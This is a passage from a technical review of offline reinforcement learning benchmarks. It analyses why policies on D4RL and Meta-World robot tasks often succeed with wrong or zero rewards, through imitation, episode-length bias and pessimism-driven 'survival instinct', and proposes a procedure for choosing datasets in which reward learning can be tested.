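|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | 61.0 | 6.1 | 16.5 | 79.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
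| Hopper medium | 57.4 | 43.0 | 53.1 | 85.0 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 109.2 | 77.9 | 52.8 | 88.8 | 47.4 | 49.7 |
| Hopper expert | 110.3 | 24.3 | 66.7 | 101.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 57.7 | 0.7 | 15.5 | 74.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Walker2d medium | 78.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 111.0 | 28.0 | 106.2 | 109.3 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Walker2d expert | 110.9 | 111.0 | 108.4 | 108.3 | 108.3 | 108.2 |

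Without terminal transitions, CQL scores almost the same with the true reward as with zero rewards, and IQL does better with zero rewards on six of the eight datasets in the table. Even with the true reward, removing terminal transitions shortens episodes on Hopper's expert data from 907 steps to 17.7 for CQL and from 993 to 238 for IQL. Wrong rewards alone therefore can't explain the failures of CQL and IQL on these robots. Li and colleagues suspect that value estimates become less stable without terminal signals.

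That instability may also explain why IQL with zero rewards doesn't always match BC, as it should in theory. The two score within a point of each other on Hopper's medium and medium-expert data, but on its expert data IQL scores 66.7 and BC 110.6. The learned values may have drifted away from zero during training, giving some actions more weight than others even though every reward was zero. BC's score is therefore only a rough estimate of IQL's zero-reward score when the data have no terminal transitions.

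Deleting the terminal transitions affects ATAC and PSPI much less. Their true-reward scores change little on most datasets, so their results with wrong rewards are more trustworthy. The random Hopper dataset is an exception. The deletion raises ATAC's true-reward score there from 5.6 to 18.8, compared with 22.6 for zero rewards and 18.4 for random rewards. Most of the apparent advantage of these two wrong rewards on this dataset therefore comes from the deletion. The negated reward still scores higher, at 30.5.

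Shin and colleagues' CQL runs suggest that the controls can give very different results when terminal transitions are kept. They describe no change to the data apart from the rewards, and they note that early endings let a learner with a constant reward distinguish good trajectories from bad ones. On Hopper's medium-replay data, their CQL policy gets normalised scores of 61 with the average reward, 18 with zeros and 77 with the true reward. In Li and colleagues' experiment, CQL scored no higher than 7.6 on that dataset with any wrong reward. Reward-labelling tests normally keep the terminal flags, so the relevant control on Hopper and Walker2d is a positive constant with the flags intact. Neither study reports that run for IQL, the learner most of these tests use.

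### HalfCheetah in the two studies

The studies seem to disagree about HalfCheetah. Shin and colleagues report degradation of 20% or less on all five datasets in their main table, while Li and colleagues find that good performance on this robot usually requires a good reward. Terminal transitions can't be the cause, because HalfCheetah episodes never end early. Each cell in the next table gives the normalised score with the true reward, followed by the best score with a wrong or constant reward. Columns marked 2023a are from Shin and colleagues, and those marked 2023b are from Li and colleagues.

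| HalfCheetah dataset | AWR, 2023a | CQL, 2023a | CQL, 2023b | IQL, 2023b | ATAC, 2023b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.3 / 1.9 | 27.6 / 1.0 | 30.7 / 1.0 | 18.6 / 2.2 | 2.2 / 2.2 |
| Medium-replay | 35.6 / 33.9 | 47.4 / 11.5 | 48.2 / 34.2 | 43.7 / 36.1 | 47.4 / 40.3 |
| Medium | 35.2 / 34.3 | 46.9 / 43.6 | 57.2 / 43.5 | 50.0 / 42.3 | 51.2 / 43.1 |
| Medium-expert | 7.7 / 6.8 | 30.8 / 46.6 | 75.2 / 81.2 | 94.8 / 70.8 | 91.5 / 46.4 |
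| Expert | 6.0 / 6.4 | 4.3 / 30.8 | 92.3 / 94.0 | 96.8 / 92.9 | 94.0 / 93.1 |

Most of the disagreement comes from AWR. On the medium and medium-replay data, it scores about 35 with the true reward, no better than BC in Li and colleagues' experiment, so there is little improvement for a wrong reward to remove. CQL, IQL and ATAC improve on the recorded behaviour when the reward is correct and lose that improvement when it is wrong. On the medium-expert and expert data, AWR fails with every reward, so its low degradation there is uninformative.

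In both studies, the reward matters to CQL on the random and medium-replay data, but CQL's scores without it differ. On medium-replay, the zero-reward policy scores −2 in Shin and colleagues' study and 34.2 in Li and colleagues'. The strength of the pessimism may explain the gap. Shin and colleagues used a fixed weight of 5 for CQL's penalty on unrecorded actions, while Li and colleagues chose 100 after tuning. Other differences in the code or data version could also have contributed.

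The medium-expert results are harder to reconcile. ATAC's score falls by half without the true reward, but CQL and DT score slightly higher with zero rewards than with the true ones. BCQ, an older algorithm tested by Shin and colleagues, scores 90 with the true reward and 92 with the average reward. Half the dataset is expert behaviour, so a learner that happens to settle on that half can reach an expert score without guidance from the reward. The true reward's advantage over the control ranges from 45 points with ATAC to below zero with BCQ, so a published control score can't replace a new control run with a different learner.

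## Why a policy can succeed without the right reward

A learner that ignores its rewards and copies expert data will score like an expert. Imitation therefore explains some of the control runs, but not those in which a policy trained with wrong rewards does far better than BC. On Hopper's medium data, for example, BC scores 53 and ATAC with zero rewards scores 94.

At least two other mechanisms let a policy succeed without the right reward. Episode endings can indicate which behaviour was good, even if every reward is the same. Pessimism can favour policies that stay within the data for a long time, and on some datasets those policies have high true returns. Which mechanism matters depends on both the learner and the dataset.

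### When the learner falls back on imitation

When every reward is zero, AWR and IQL both become BC. Shin and colleagues derive this for AWR. The recorded returns $G$ and the fitted values $V$ are all zero, so every action has weight $e^{(G-V)/\beta} = 1$.

IQL computes $Q$ and $V$ from each other rather than from recorded returns, so the argument needs one more step. With zero rewards, $Q(s,a)=\gamma V(s')$. If $m$ is the largest absolute value of $V$ in any state, then $|Q|$ is at most $\gamma m$. Each $V(s)$ is a weighted average of the $Q$ values in that state, so $|V(s)|$ is also at most $\gamma m$. Therefore $m\le\gamma m$, and since $\gamma<1$, $m=0$. $Q$ and $V$ are then zero everywhere, so every weight is again 1.

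A constant reward $c$ has the same effect on IQL if episodes never end. Every state is worth $c/(1-\gamma)$, so no action looks better than another. These results hold for exact values, which neural networks only approximate.

An algorithm can perform well on D4RL's expert datasets by imitation alone. Shin and colleagues point out that this applies to two broad classes of algorithm: those that train only on recorded actions, such as AWR, and those that keep the policy close to the behaviour policy, such as BCQ. If all the recorded actions are expert actions, both will produce a policy close to the expert's, whatever the rewards.

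On other data, imitation does little better than the recorded behaviour. BC scores 53.3 on Hopper's medium data, above the recorded episodes' average of 44.3, perhaps because it averages out some of the noise in the recorded actions. But it imitates the good and bad parts of a mixed dataset alike.

### Episode endings as a hidden reward

Suppose the reward is +1 at every step and the discount factor is 0.99. An agent with $L$ steps left before its episode ends will collect

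$$1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{L-1}=\frac{1-0.99^{L}}{1-0.99}$$

This comes to 18 for 20 steps, 87 for 200 steps and almost exactly 100 for 1,000 steps. On Hopper, where a fall ends the episode, the resulting incentive to stay upright is strongest just before a fall. Compared with staying up indefinitely, falling after 20 steps lowers the total by 82, after 200 steps by 13, and after 500 steps by less than 1.

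A reward of −1 at every step reverses the preference. Lasting 200 steps is worth −87 and lasting 1,000 is worth −100, so the learner scores higher by falling early. Zero rewards create no preference.

Shin and colleagues describe AWR's weights under a positive constant reward as proportional to trajectory length. The exponential can make the weights grow faster than that. With $\beta=10$, an action followed by 1,000 more steps gets about 3.8 times the weight of an action from the same state followed by 200.

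Episode endings help the learner only if the data mark them and long episodes are better than short ones. Most Hopper and Walker2d datasets meet both conditions. In a goal-reaching task, success may end the episode, and then a negative constant reward helps instead, because each extra step lowers the return. Dong and colleagues' shift of −2 per step in AntMaze may work this way, if reaching the goal counts as an ending and the shifted rewards stay negative.

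Kostrikov and colleagues (2018) had already found this problem in online imitation learning, in methods that train a discriminator $D(s,a)$ to estimate the probability that a transition came from the expert and then turn its output into a reward. A common choice, $-\log(1-D)$, is always positive, so the agent can collect more reward by prolonging the episode even if the discriminator has learned nothing. Another, $\log D$, is always negative, so the agent can limit its losses by finishing early. They addressed this by learning a reward for the state after an episode ends, instead of fixing it at zero. ORIL uses the discriminator's output itself, a number between 0 and 1, as the reward, so its labels also favor longer episodes.

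Freire and colleagues (2020) found that a constant reward of +1 or −1 is often sufficient, which fits this explanation. The sign determines whether the agent seeks long or short episodes, and on some benchmarks doing so is most of the task.

### The Decision Transformer and its target return

DT learns to predict recorded actions and takes the return only as an input. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, study the family of methods to which it belongs, which they call RL via supervised learning. These methods maximise

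$$\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t,\omega)$$

where $\omega$ describes what happened after step $t$, such as the average reward over the rest of the episode. After training, the user sets $\omega$ to a high value and the policy should produce the actions that preceded high returns.

The method has no value function, and its loss measures only how well the network predicts actions. A reward can affect the policy only through $\omega$, and only if knowing $\omega$ makes the action easier to predict. If every reward is zero, $\omega$ is always zero and training reduces to imitation.

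$\omega$ can still carry information about when an episode ended. Emmons and colleagues compute it by dividing the reward collected after step $t$ by the number of steps left until the time limit, so the steps after a fall count as zeros. If every step before a fall earns a reward of +1, $\omega$ is the fraction of the remaining time that the robot stayed up. A user who sets $\omega$ to 1 is asking for the behaviour of a robot that never fell.

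A single policy generated every episode in Hopper's medium data, so its action in a given state should be much the same whether the episode turned out long or short. The return then adds little to the prediction of the action. DT scored between 62.4 and 63.5 on this data with all four rewards. Li and colleagues set the target return by drawing from the top 10% of returns under the reward used in training. With negated rewards, they were in effect targeting the worst trajectories, and DT still scored 62.6.

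Even with zero rewards, DT scores 60.7 on Hopper's medium-replay data, compared with 26.7 for BC, so the two methods aren't equivalent. One possible reason for the gap is that DT receives the last 20 steps, which could help it identify which of the many recorded policies it is following and continue in the same way. BC has to blend all the policies because it receives only the current state.

### Survival instinct

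The peg-insertion task from Meta-World separates the effect of episode termination from that of pessimism. In Li and colleagues' version, success ends an episode, while failed episodes run for 500 steps, so random rewards between 0 and 1 favor not finishing. As expected, IQL's success rate falls from 61% with zero rewards, close to BC's 58%, to 34% with random ones. ATAC has the same data and the same incentive to delay, but it succeeds 88% of the time with zero rewards and 83% with random ones.

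A pessimistic learner assigns low values to actions that the data do not cover, and these low values spread to earlier states. If every recorded action in a state leads to a point where the data stop, that state gets a low value, and so do the states that lead to it. The learner therefore tends to choose actions that let it keep taking recorded actions for a long time. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct.

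In peg insertion, a successful episode ends with no further reward or penalty, but a failed one is cut off at the time limit, with no record of what comes next. The discount factor in these runs was 0.998, so 500 steps at an average reward of 0.5 are worth about 158. ATAC's settings allow value estimates as low as −1,000. If ATAC assigns that value to the last state of a failed episode, the discounted loss is about 368, which is more than the rewards collected by delaying, so finishing the task is better. Pessimism can therefore outweigh the incentive to delay, but only if the learner passes the low value back through hundreds of steps.

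Li and colleagues state the idea as a constrained problem. Let $\tilde r$ be the reward in the training data, right or wrong, and let $J_{\tilde r}(\pi)$ be a policy's discounted return under it. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of the data, and define a cost $c_\mu(s,a)$ that is 1 if $\mu(s,a)=0$ and 0 otherwise. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_\pi J_{\tilde r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_\mu}(\pi)\le 0$$

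Since the cost is never negative, the constraint forbids any step outside the data support.

This constraint is implicit in the kind of guarantee the algorithms offer. Li and colleagues call an algorithm $R$-admissible if its policy does well under every reward function that matches the training rewards on the data and takes any value between $-R$ and 1 elsewhere. One such function is $\tilde r-\lambda c_\mu$, which subtracts $\lambda$ for each step outside the data's support. To do well under that function, a policy must stay almost entirely within the support.

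When all rewards are zero, there is no return to maximize, so any policy that stays within the support of the data is a solution. BC isn't guaranteed to find such a policy. It chooses recorded actions at each step, but a recorded action can lead to a state from which the dataset contains no continuation.

Survival instinct also differs from the effect of episode endings on Hopper. If the data mark a fall as an ending, the learner sets the value after it to zero, so the sign of the reward determines whether falling is attractive. In their wrong-reward runs, Li and colleagues removed the falls, so the data stop just before them. A pessimistic learner then treats whatever follows as bad, regardless of the reward's sign.

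ATAC's settings permit this assumption. With a discount factor of 0.99 and zero rewards, they allow value estimates down to −200, even though the correct value of every policy is zero. IQL only averages values from recorded transitions, so with zero rewards it can only imitate the data. On Hopper's medium data, the recorded episodes last 457 steps on average. BC stays up for an average of 541 steps, zero-reward IQL for 539 and zero-reward ATAC for 999.7.

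### A grid world with lava

Li and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a five-by-five grid. An agent starts in the top-right corner and can move forward, turn left or turn right. It has 20 steps to reach a key. The reward is +1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava, and −0.01 for any other step before the agent has the key. After that, it can stay there without penalty.

The dataset contains 500 episodes but only two different trajectories. In 100 episodes the agent takes the best route to the key, and in the other 400 it walks into lava. The recording stops as soon as the agent touches lava, while the successful episodes run to the end.

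BC takes the most common recorded action in each state, which leads it into the lava and gives it a return of −1.19. The pessimistic learner is PEVI, which works backwards from the last step and estimates the value of each action from the data. It subtracts a penalty of $\beta/\sqrt{n}$ from the value of an action recorded $n$ times. If a state has no recorded action at a given time step, PEVI gives that state a value lower than any return the agent could get.

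Suppose all rewards are zero, $\beta=1$, and the agent touches lava on the fifth step. The dataset records no action after that, so the next state gets a value of −16. Each action on the successful route occurs at least 100 times, so its penalty is at most 0.1, and the penalties over 20 steps total at most 2. PEVI therefore chooses the route to the key.

Random and negated rewards lead to the same policy. Negation makes the lava worth +1 and the key −1, but PEVI gives the unrecorded state a value low enough to cancel the gain from touching lava. Its return is 0.92, the best possible, with the true reward and all three wrong ones.

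The example is deliberately easy. The best route is already in the data, and keeping only the longest episodes would reveal it without RL. BC also fails partly because it always takes the most common action. If it sampled actions in proportion to their frequency, and the two routes separated only once, it would reach the key about a fifth of the time. The grid shows that cutting bad episodes short puts information about the task into the data, and that a pessimistic learner can extract this information without a useful reward.

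### When staying in the data is a good policy

Survival instinct produces a good policy only if the policies that stay within the data are good ones. Li and colleagues call this property positive data bias. Let $r$ be the true reward and $\pi^*$ the best policy under it. A data distribution is $1/\epsilon$-positively biased for a class of training rewards if

$$J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi)\le\epsilon+O(\delta)$$

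for every reward in the class and every policy $\pi$ that solves the constrained problem for that reward to within $\delta$. The smaller $\epsilon$ is, the less the choice of training reward can hurt. If $\epsilon$ is zero, the bias is infinite.

Expert data are the clearest case. If the optimal policy generated the dataset, only that policy stays within the data's support, so the bias is infinite for every bounded reward. If the expert is deterministic but slightly worse than optimal, $\epsilon$ is the amount by which it falls short of optimal.

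This property can fail when the expert acts partly at random. If the expert occasionally takes a terrible action, that action is part of the support, and a wrong reward could lead the learner to take it every time. BC would still do well because it would copy the mistake only as often as the expert made it.

A dataset can also be biased for some rewards and not for others. If a reward differs from the true one only by a term of the form $b(s)-\gamma b(s')$, it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, and any dataset is infinitely biased for it.

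Length bias is the most important form of positive data bias on Hopper and Walker2d. In most of these datasets, longer trajectories have higher true returns because an episode stops when the robot falls. In Li and colleagues' plot of Hopper's medium data, scores are almost proportional to episode length.

According to Li and colleagues, a dataset has length bias if every recorded step earns close to the maximum reward, or if no recorded action is much worse than the best one available in its state. The Hopper and Walker2d datasets other than medium-replay, which they say satisfy these conditions, can do so only loosely. Each Hopper episode starts almost at rest, where a step earns about 1, while the expert averages 3.6 per step. And since most medium episodes end in a fall, some of the recorded actions must have been serious mistakes. Li and colleagues also prove a version with a weaker requirement,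 that actions which barely shorten survival are close to optimal, which is more plausible for these robots.

The reported averages allow a rough check of length bias. On Hopper's medium data, the mean recorded return is about 1,421 over 457 steps, or 3.11 per step. A robot that moved the same way but never fell would collect about 3,109 in 1,000 steps, which is a normalised score of 96. The table repeats this calculation for six datasets and compares each prediction with ATAC's lowest and highest scores under the three wrong rewards.

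| Dataset | Recorded score | Mean recorded length | Predicted score without falls | ATAC, wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 44.3 | 457 | 96 | 91.5 to 94.0 |
| Walker2d medium | 62.0 | 840 | 74 | 72.7 to 76.8 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 40.7 | 1,000 | 41 | 41.4 to 43.1 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 15.0 | 197 | 74 | 48.1 to 77.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 14.8 | 276 | 54 | 42.3 to 67.2 |
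| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 64.4 | 1,000 | 64 | 41.0 to 46.4 |

The prediction is within five points on all three medium datasets, each of which comes from a single policy. With a wrong reward, ATAC seems to learn the recorded behaviour without the falls. On Hopper this more than doubles the score, because the medium policy is nearly as fast as the expert but keeps falling over. HalfCheetah has no falls to remove, so its score does not improve.

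The prediction is much less accurate on the other three datasets, which mix several policies. In these datasets, a robot can survive in more than one way, at very different speeds, and the reward affects which way the algorithm learns. With negated rewards, the solution to the constrained problem is a policy that stays within the data while earning as little true reward as possible. On Hopper's medium-replay data, standing still does this, which would explain why PSPI's policy there seems only to balance.

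### The theorem and its assumptions

Li and colleagues combine survival instinct and positive data bias in one result. If the data are $1/\epsilon$-positively biased for a class of rewards and the algorithm is pessimistic enough, then for any training reward in the class the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies, with high probability,

$$J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\hat\pi)\le\epsilon+O(\iota)$$

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr\big(\hat\pi\text{ has left the data support by step }t\big)\le\iota$$

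The error $\iota$ shrinks as the dataset grows and the algorithm becomes more pessimistic. The first inequality limits the loss of true return, and the second limits the chance that the policy ever leaves the region the data covers.

The informal version of the theorem assumes that the data cover every state and action the optimal policy visits. This is doubtful for D4RL's medium and random files, since no near-optimal policy took part in recording them. The formal version needs less:

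- The training rewards lie between −1 and 1.
- At least one policy can stay within the support forever.
- Small violations of the constraint bring only small gains in training reward.
- The data adequately cover the solution of the constrained problem.

Any shortage of good behaviour in the data then shows up as a larger $\epsilon$.

One consequence is what Li and colleagues call double robustness, a name borrowed from methods for evaluating a policy on fixed data. If the data cover the optimal policy, offline RL can find a near-optimal policy when either the reward is correct or the data have a strong enough positive bias. Online RL can't rely on data bias in this way, because the agent explores and will find any behaviour that a wrong reward favours.

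Most of the theorem's substance is in the step from pessimism to the constrained problem. The next step, from the constrained problem to a high true return, nearly restates the definition of positive data bias. The theorem therefore can't predict which datasets will produce good policies from wrong rewards unless the bias is already known. Li and colleagues estimate the bias for D4RL by running the same controls that the theory is meant to explain. They leave measuring it without offline RL to future work.

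### How much pessimism is enough

The theorem requires an algorithm to be $R$-admissible with

$$R=\frac{K}{\delta}+2$$

Here $K$ is an upper limit on how much training reward a policy could gain by slightly violating the constraint, and $\delta$ is the tolerated violation. If all rewards are zero, the policy can't gain any, so $K=0$ and $R=2$ is enough. For other rewards, $K$ can be as large as 100 with a discount factor of 0.99. If $\delta=1$, which is 1% of the maximum possible cost, the algorithm must allow for rewards of −102 outside the data, even though no recorded reward is below −1.

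ATAC's lowest allowed value of −200 is what a reward of −2 at every step would produce. That seems to be about enough pessimism for zero rewards, although a misleading reward could require far more. Lower values of ATAC's $\beta$ make it more pessimistic, and consistent with this, the best $\beta$ with negated rewards was low on all but one of the 15 D4RL datasets.

Li and colleagues list ATAC and PSPI as admissible algorithms, but not IQL, CQL or DT. CQL's collapse on Walker2d with wrong rewards therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, but it shows that an algorithm can be pessimistic about unrecorded actions without gaining the long-term behaviour the theorem describes.

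The list includes MOPO, which Zeng and colleagues used to train policies on their learned rewards, but only if its penalty outside the data is comparable in size to the largest possible value. Li and colleagues omit the proof. Zeng and colleagues' penalty depends on the uncertainty of an ensemble of networks, which may not be that large. Survival instinct may well contribute to Zeng and colleagues' scores on Hopper and Walker2d, but the theorem doesn't establish this, and Li and colleagues tested no model-based algorithm.

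The theory also does not account for the difficulty of finding a policy that survives. Training can fail even with the true reward. In Meta-World's box-closing task, ATAC succeeds 20% of the time with the true reward and 50% with zero rewards, while BC succeeds 57% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that overfitting or errors in optimisation over long horizons cause the failures.

Li and colleagues tested the safety guarantee more directly on 16 tasks from SafetyGymnasium, a benchmark in which simulated robots incur costs for unsafe behaviour. They deleted every transition with a cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest. If the policies had stayed within the remaining data, they would have incurred no cost. ATAC kept its cost within the benchmark's limit on nine tasks and PSPI on six. The specialised safe algorithms, one chosen for comparison on each task, stayed within the limit on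 seven. On the four tasks named "circle", ATAC's cost was between 2.8 and 6.0 times the limit. These results are preliminary, since they come from three seeds and the settings were chosen using the measured cost and reward, but they show that practical algorithms can often leave the data support.

Support is an awkward concept for D4RL. It includes every action that has any chance of occurring, and the usual SAC policy samples actions from a Gaussian, which gives every possible action some chance. If such a policy recorded the data, the support formally contains every action in every state it visits, so the constraint rules out very little. In a finite dataset, however, rare actions are missing or nearly so, and a pessimistic algorithm treats them as unsafe. The explanation therefore relies on the dataset's limited size, whereas the theorem's guarantee becomes exact only with unlimited data.

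### Data that break the link

Neither episode endings nor pessimism helps much on HalfCheetah, where an episode runs to the time limit even if the robot is lying on its back. Li and colleagues describe the remaining effect as similar to imitation, with policies getting expert scores when trained on the expert data and mediocre scores when trained on the medium data.

The Maze2D data gives an imitating policy even less guidance toward the test goal. The dataset is one continuous trajectory between random goals, so episode endings carry no information, and a ball can stay within the data forever without going near the test goal. A policy that imitates this data learns to wander in the same way. This is consistent with the large drop in performance Shin and colleagues found in both mazes when they removed the true reward.

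More varied data generally weaken the link. A wider support can contain better policies, so it can raise the score a learner can reach with the true reward. It also contains more bad policies that survive, so the learner relies more on the reward to rule them out. Li and colleagues conclude that a diverse dataset can hurt performance when no good reward is available, contrary to the common advice to collect the most exploratory data possible.

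Pessimism can also bias the policy away from what the user wants. If the recorded behaviour consistently avoids the desired outcome, the policy will avoid it too, and Li and colleagues warn that even the correct reward would then fail to produce the right behaviour.

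## Choosing datasets and settings in which the reward matters

A dataset can test a learned reward only if the downstream learner does much worse without the true reward. This depends on the learner and its settings as well as the data, so researchers have to check this in the setup they plan to use.

### A selection procedure

The check comes before any reward learning and needs only ordinary training runs:

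1. Fix the dataset version, the downstream learner, the treatment of terminal flags and the rescaling of rewards.
2. Train BC, and train the learner on the true reward. If the learner doesn't clearly beat BC, change the learner or drop the dataset.
3. Train the learner on zero, positive constant, negative constant, random and negated rewards.
4. Subtract the best of these control scores from the true-reward score. The difference is the headroom.
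5. Keep the dataset if the headroom is large compared with the variation between random seeds.

A learned reward will usually score somewhere between the controls and the true reward. The test should at least be able to distinguish a reward that recovers half the headroom from one that recovers none. Let $H$ be the headroom, $s$ the standard deviation of scores between seeds, and $n$ the number of seeds for each reward. The difference between two average scores has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. For half the headroom to be at least twice this error,

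$$n\ge\frac{32s^2}{H^2}$$

With a standard deviation of 6 points, an experiment needs 3 seeds if the headroom is 20 points, 12 if it is 10, and 47 if it is 5.

Datasets chosen for their large headroom will include some whose true-reward runs were lucky, so the final comparison needs new seeds. Researchers should also choose their datasets before looking at any scores for learned rewards, because the choice can decide which method wins. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for ten offline RL and imitation algorithms on 114 datasets, most of them from Minari. In 23.8% of random subsets of 12 drawn from the 57 continuous-control datasets, an algorithm other than the overall winner came first on both of the paper's summary measures. With subsets of 20, the figure was still 15.5%.

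### Data that leave the learner a choice

The choice of reward matters more when the data contain several kinds of behaviour and only some of them suit the task, as in mixed-skill data, random data and data collected for many goals. Equal-length episodes also help, because the learner then can't use episode length to tell good behaviour from bad. The choice of reward may not matter if the data come from experts, if episodes can end early, or if the learner is too weak to benefit from the true reward.

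In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) built new datasets instead of using D4RL because of the control runs by Shin and colleagues and by Li and colleagues. Their method learns rewards from preferences between short recorded segments. For eight Meta-World tasks and three robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, they used the replay buffers of SAC agents trained to a medium level of skill. They also made "medium-expert" datasets for three Meta-World tasks.

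They then trained IQL on each dataset with the true reward and three wrong ones, using six seeds. The table shows success rates in percent, except for the last three rows, which show returns.

| Dataset | True | Zero | Random | Negated | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press, replay | 88.3 | 12.1 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 75.3 |
| Button press with wall, replay | 56.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 54.6 |
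| Box close, replay | 93.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 92.9 |
| Dial turn, replay | 75.4 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 2.4 | 59.3 |
| Sweep, replay | 98.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 97.9 |
| Sweep into, replay | 78.8 | 24.7 | 23.4 | 0.1 | 54.1 |
| Drawer open, replay | 100.0 | 25.7 | 22.3 | 0.0 | 74.3 |
| Lever pull, replay | 98.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 97.2 |
| Box close, medium-expert | 65.0 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 61.3 |
| Sweep, medium-expert | 85.3 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 80.3 |
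| Hammer, medium-expert | 65.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 62.7 |
| Hopper hop, replay | 158.0 | 18.9 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 138.2 |
| Walker walk, replay | 839.6 | 189.6 | 234.1 | 28.8 | 605.5 |
| Humanoid walk, replay | 250.9 | 60.4 | 65.1 | 1.4 | 185.8 |

The smallest headroom on Meta-World is 54 points, and no score there has a reported spread above 12, so six seeds are plenty.

Li and colleagues also used Meta-World, but IQL did about as well with zero rewards as with the true reward in their experiments. Since the simulator is the same, the trajectories probably explain most of the difference. Li and colleagues' trajectories all show a controller attempting the right task. In each medium-expert set from Choi and colleagues, only 50 of the 600 trajectories show the expert policy on the intended task. Another 50 show it with the objects and goals in different positions, 100 come from the expert for a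 different task, 200 are random, and 200 mix expert and random actions, chosen with equal probability. A policy that imitates this mixture rarely succeeds.

Episode endings may also have contributed. Unlike Li and colleagues, Choi and colleagues don't mention ending episodes at success, and on their Meta-World data the zero-reward and random-reward scores never differ by more than 3.4 points, as one would expect from episodes of equal length.

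Even a dataset with large headroom may not separate a good learned reward from a mediocre one. On the drawer task, the simplest reward model that Choi and colleagues tested, trained on 500 preferences, succeeds 98.1% of the time, and their own method succeeds 99.4% of the time. On box closing, the same two methods reach 10.3% and 51.5%, while the true reward reaches 93.4%. A rough reward is therefore enough for the drawer task, but box closing needs a fairly accurate one. A further run with a deliberately damaged version of the true reward would show this difference before any reward learning starts.

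In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) offer a possible reason why rough rewards can be enough. In problems with a finite number of states, they label only some states with the true reward and set the rest to zero or the minimum. A well-chosen subset of labels can produce a near-optimal policy. The most useful labels lie along the best trajectories and in states from which the agent can recover after a mistake. So a policy trained on a learned reward may score well on a dataset with ample headroom even if the reward is wrong in most states.

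A learned reward can also score higher than the true reward. In the button-pressing task with a wall, the reward that Choi and colleagues learned from 500 preferences gives 79.1%, compared with 56.3% for the true reward. Some wrong rewards are easier to learn from than the true one, and in those cases the headroom understates how much a reward can contribute.

### D4RL by family

No D4RL family has the full set of runs in the procedure above, but existing runs are enough to rule out some datasets. Scores in the table are normalised unless noted otherwise.

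| Datasets | Headroom in existing runs | Use in a reward-learning test |
|---|---|---|
| Maze2D, two mazes | 48 and 100 units of return (AWR) | good candidates |
| AntMaze | no control runs by Shin or Li and colleagues | only after a negative-constant run |
| FrankaKitchen | too small to separate from rounding (AWR) | poor without more precise runs |
| Adroit | no control runs by Shin or Li and colleagues; true reward beats BC by 2.4 on average (IQL) | poor |
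| HalfCheetah random | 30 (CQL), 16 (IQL), 0 (ATAC) | good with CQL or IQL |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 14 (CQL), 8 (IQL), 7 (ATAC) | usable with enough seeds |
| Hopper medium-replay | 24 (ATAC), 16 (CQL) | usable after a positive-constant run |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 19 (ATAC) | usable after a positive-constant run |
| Expert data for the three robots | close to zero with learners that work | unsuitable |

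Maze2D, with its random goals, is the most natural choice. But its true reward is simple, since it only has to identify one location. Success in Maze2D is therefore weak evidence that a method could learn a complicated reward.

AntMaze may be a weaker test of learned rewards than Dong and colleagues' results suggest. In their experiment, the robot reached the goal in 65% of episodes with the true reward and 17% with behavioural cloning (BC). But if reaching the goal ends the episode, a constant reward of −1 already favours the true task of getting there quickly. A zero-reward run would not reveal this, so AntMaze needs a control run with a constant negative reward and the terminal flags intact.

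The choice of imitation baseline also matters in AntMaze. Omi and colleagues tested ten algorithms on Minari's regenerated data, and the best was ACT, which predicts short sequences of actions and never uses a reward. It beat IQL, CQL and other algorithms trained on the true reward, and it also came first on the kitchen tasks. Minari's datasets aren't identical to the D4RL originals, but the AntMaze result suggests that BC's low scores there are partly due to a weak imitation method.

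Adroit's human data are demonstrations of the task itself. The Decision Transformer performed best on Adroit in Omi and colleagues' tests, and it hardly responded to the reward in Li and colleagues' runs on the three robots. Flow's merge task is more promising because its return falls by almost half without the true reward. However, most later studies omit Flow and CARLA, and neither Shin and colleagues nor Li and colleagues ran controls on CARLA.

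HalfCheetah's random data contain almost no good behaviour to imitate, so the learner has to rely on the reward. The demonstration has to come from another dataset, because the cheetah barely moves in even the best random trajectory. ATAC can't improve on this data even with the true reward, so whether the dataset is useful depends on the learner.

### True and zero rewards as reference lines

Some researchers now include the controls in their D4RL results. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, trained IQL on 12 D4RL tasks covering the three locomotion robots, the Adroit pen and Maze2D, with rewards each learned from 68 preferences. For every task, they also trained IQL with the true reward and with zero rewards, and plotted both results next to those for the learned rewards. They treat these two results as upper and lower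 bounds for most tasks.

The plots let a reader judge the headroom for each task, which a table of learned-reward scores does not. But zero rewards are too weak a control for Hopper and Walker2d, where a positive constant reward favours staying upright. In Shin and colleagues' CQL runs on Hopper's medium-replay data, the headroom is 59 points over the zero-reward run but only 16 over the average-reward run.

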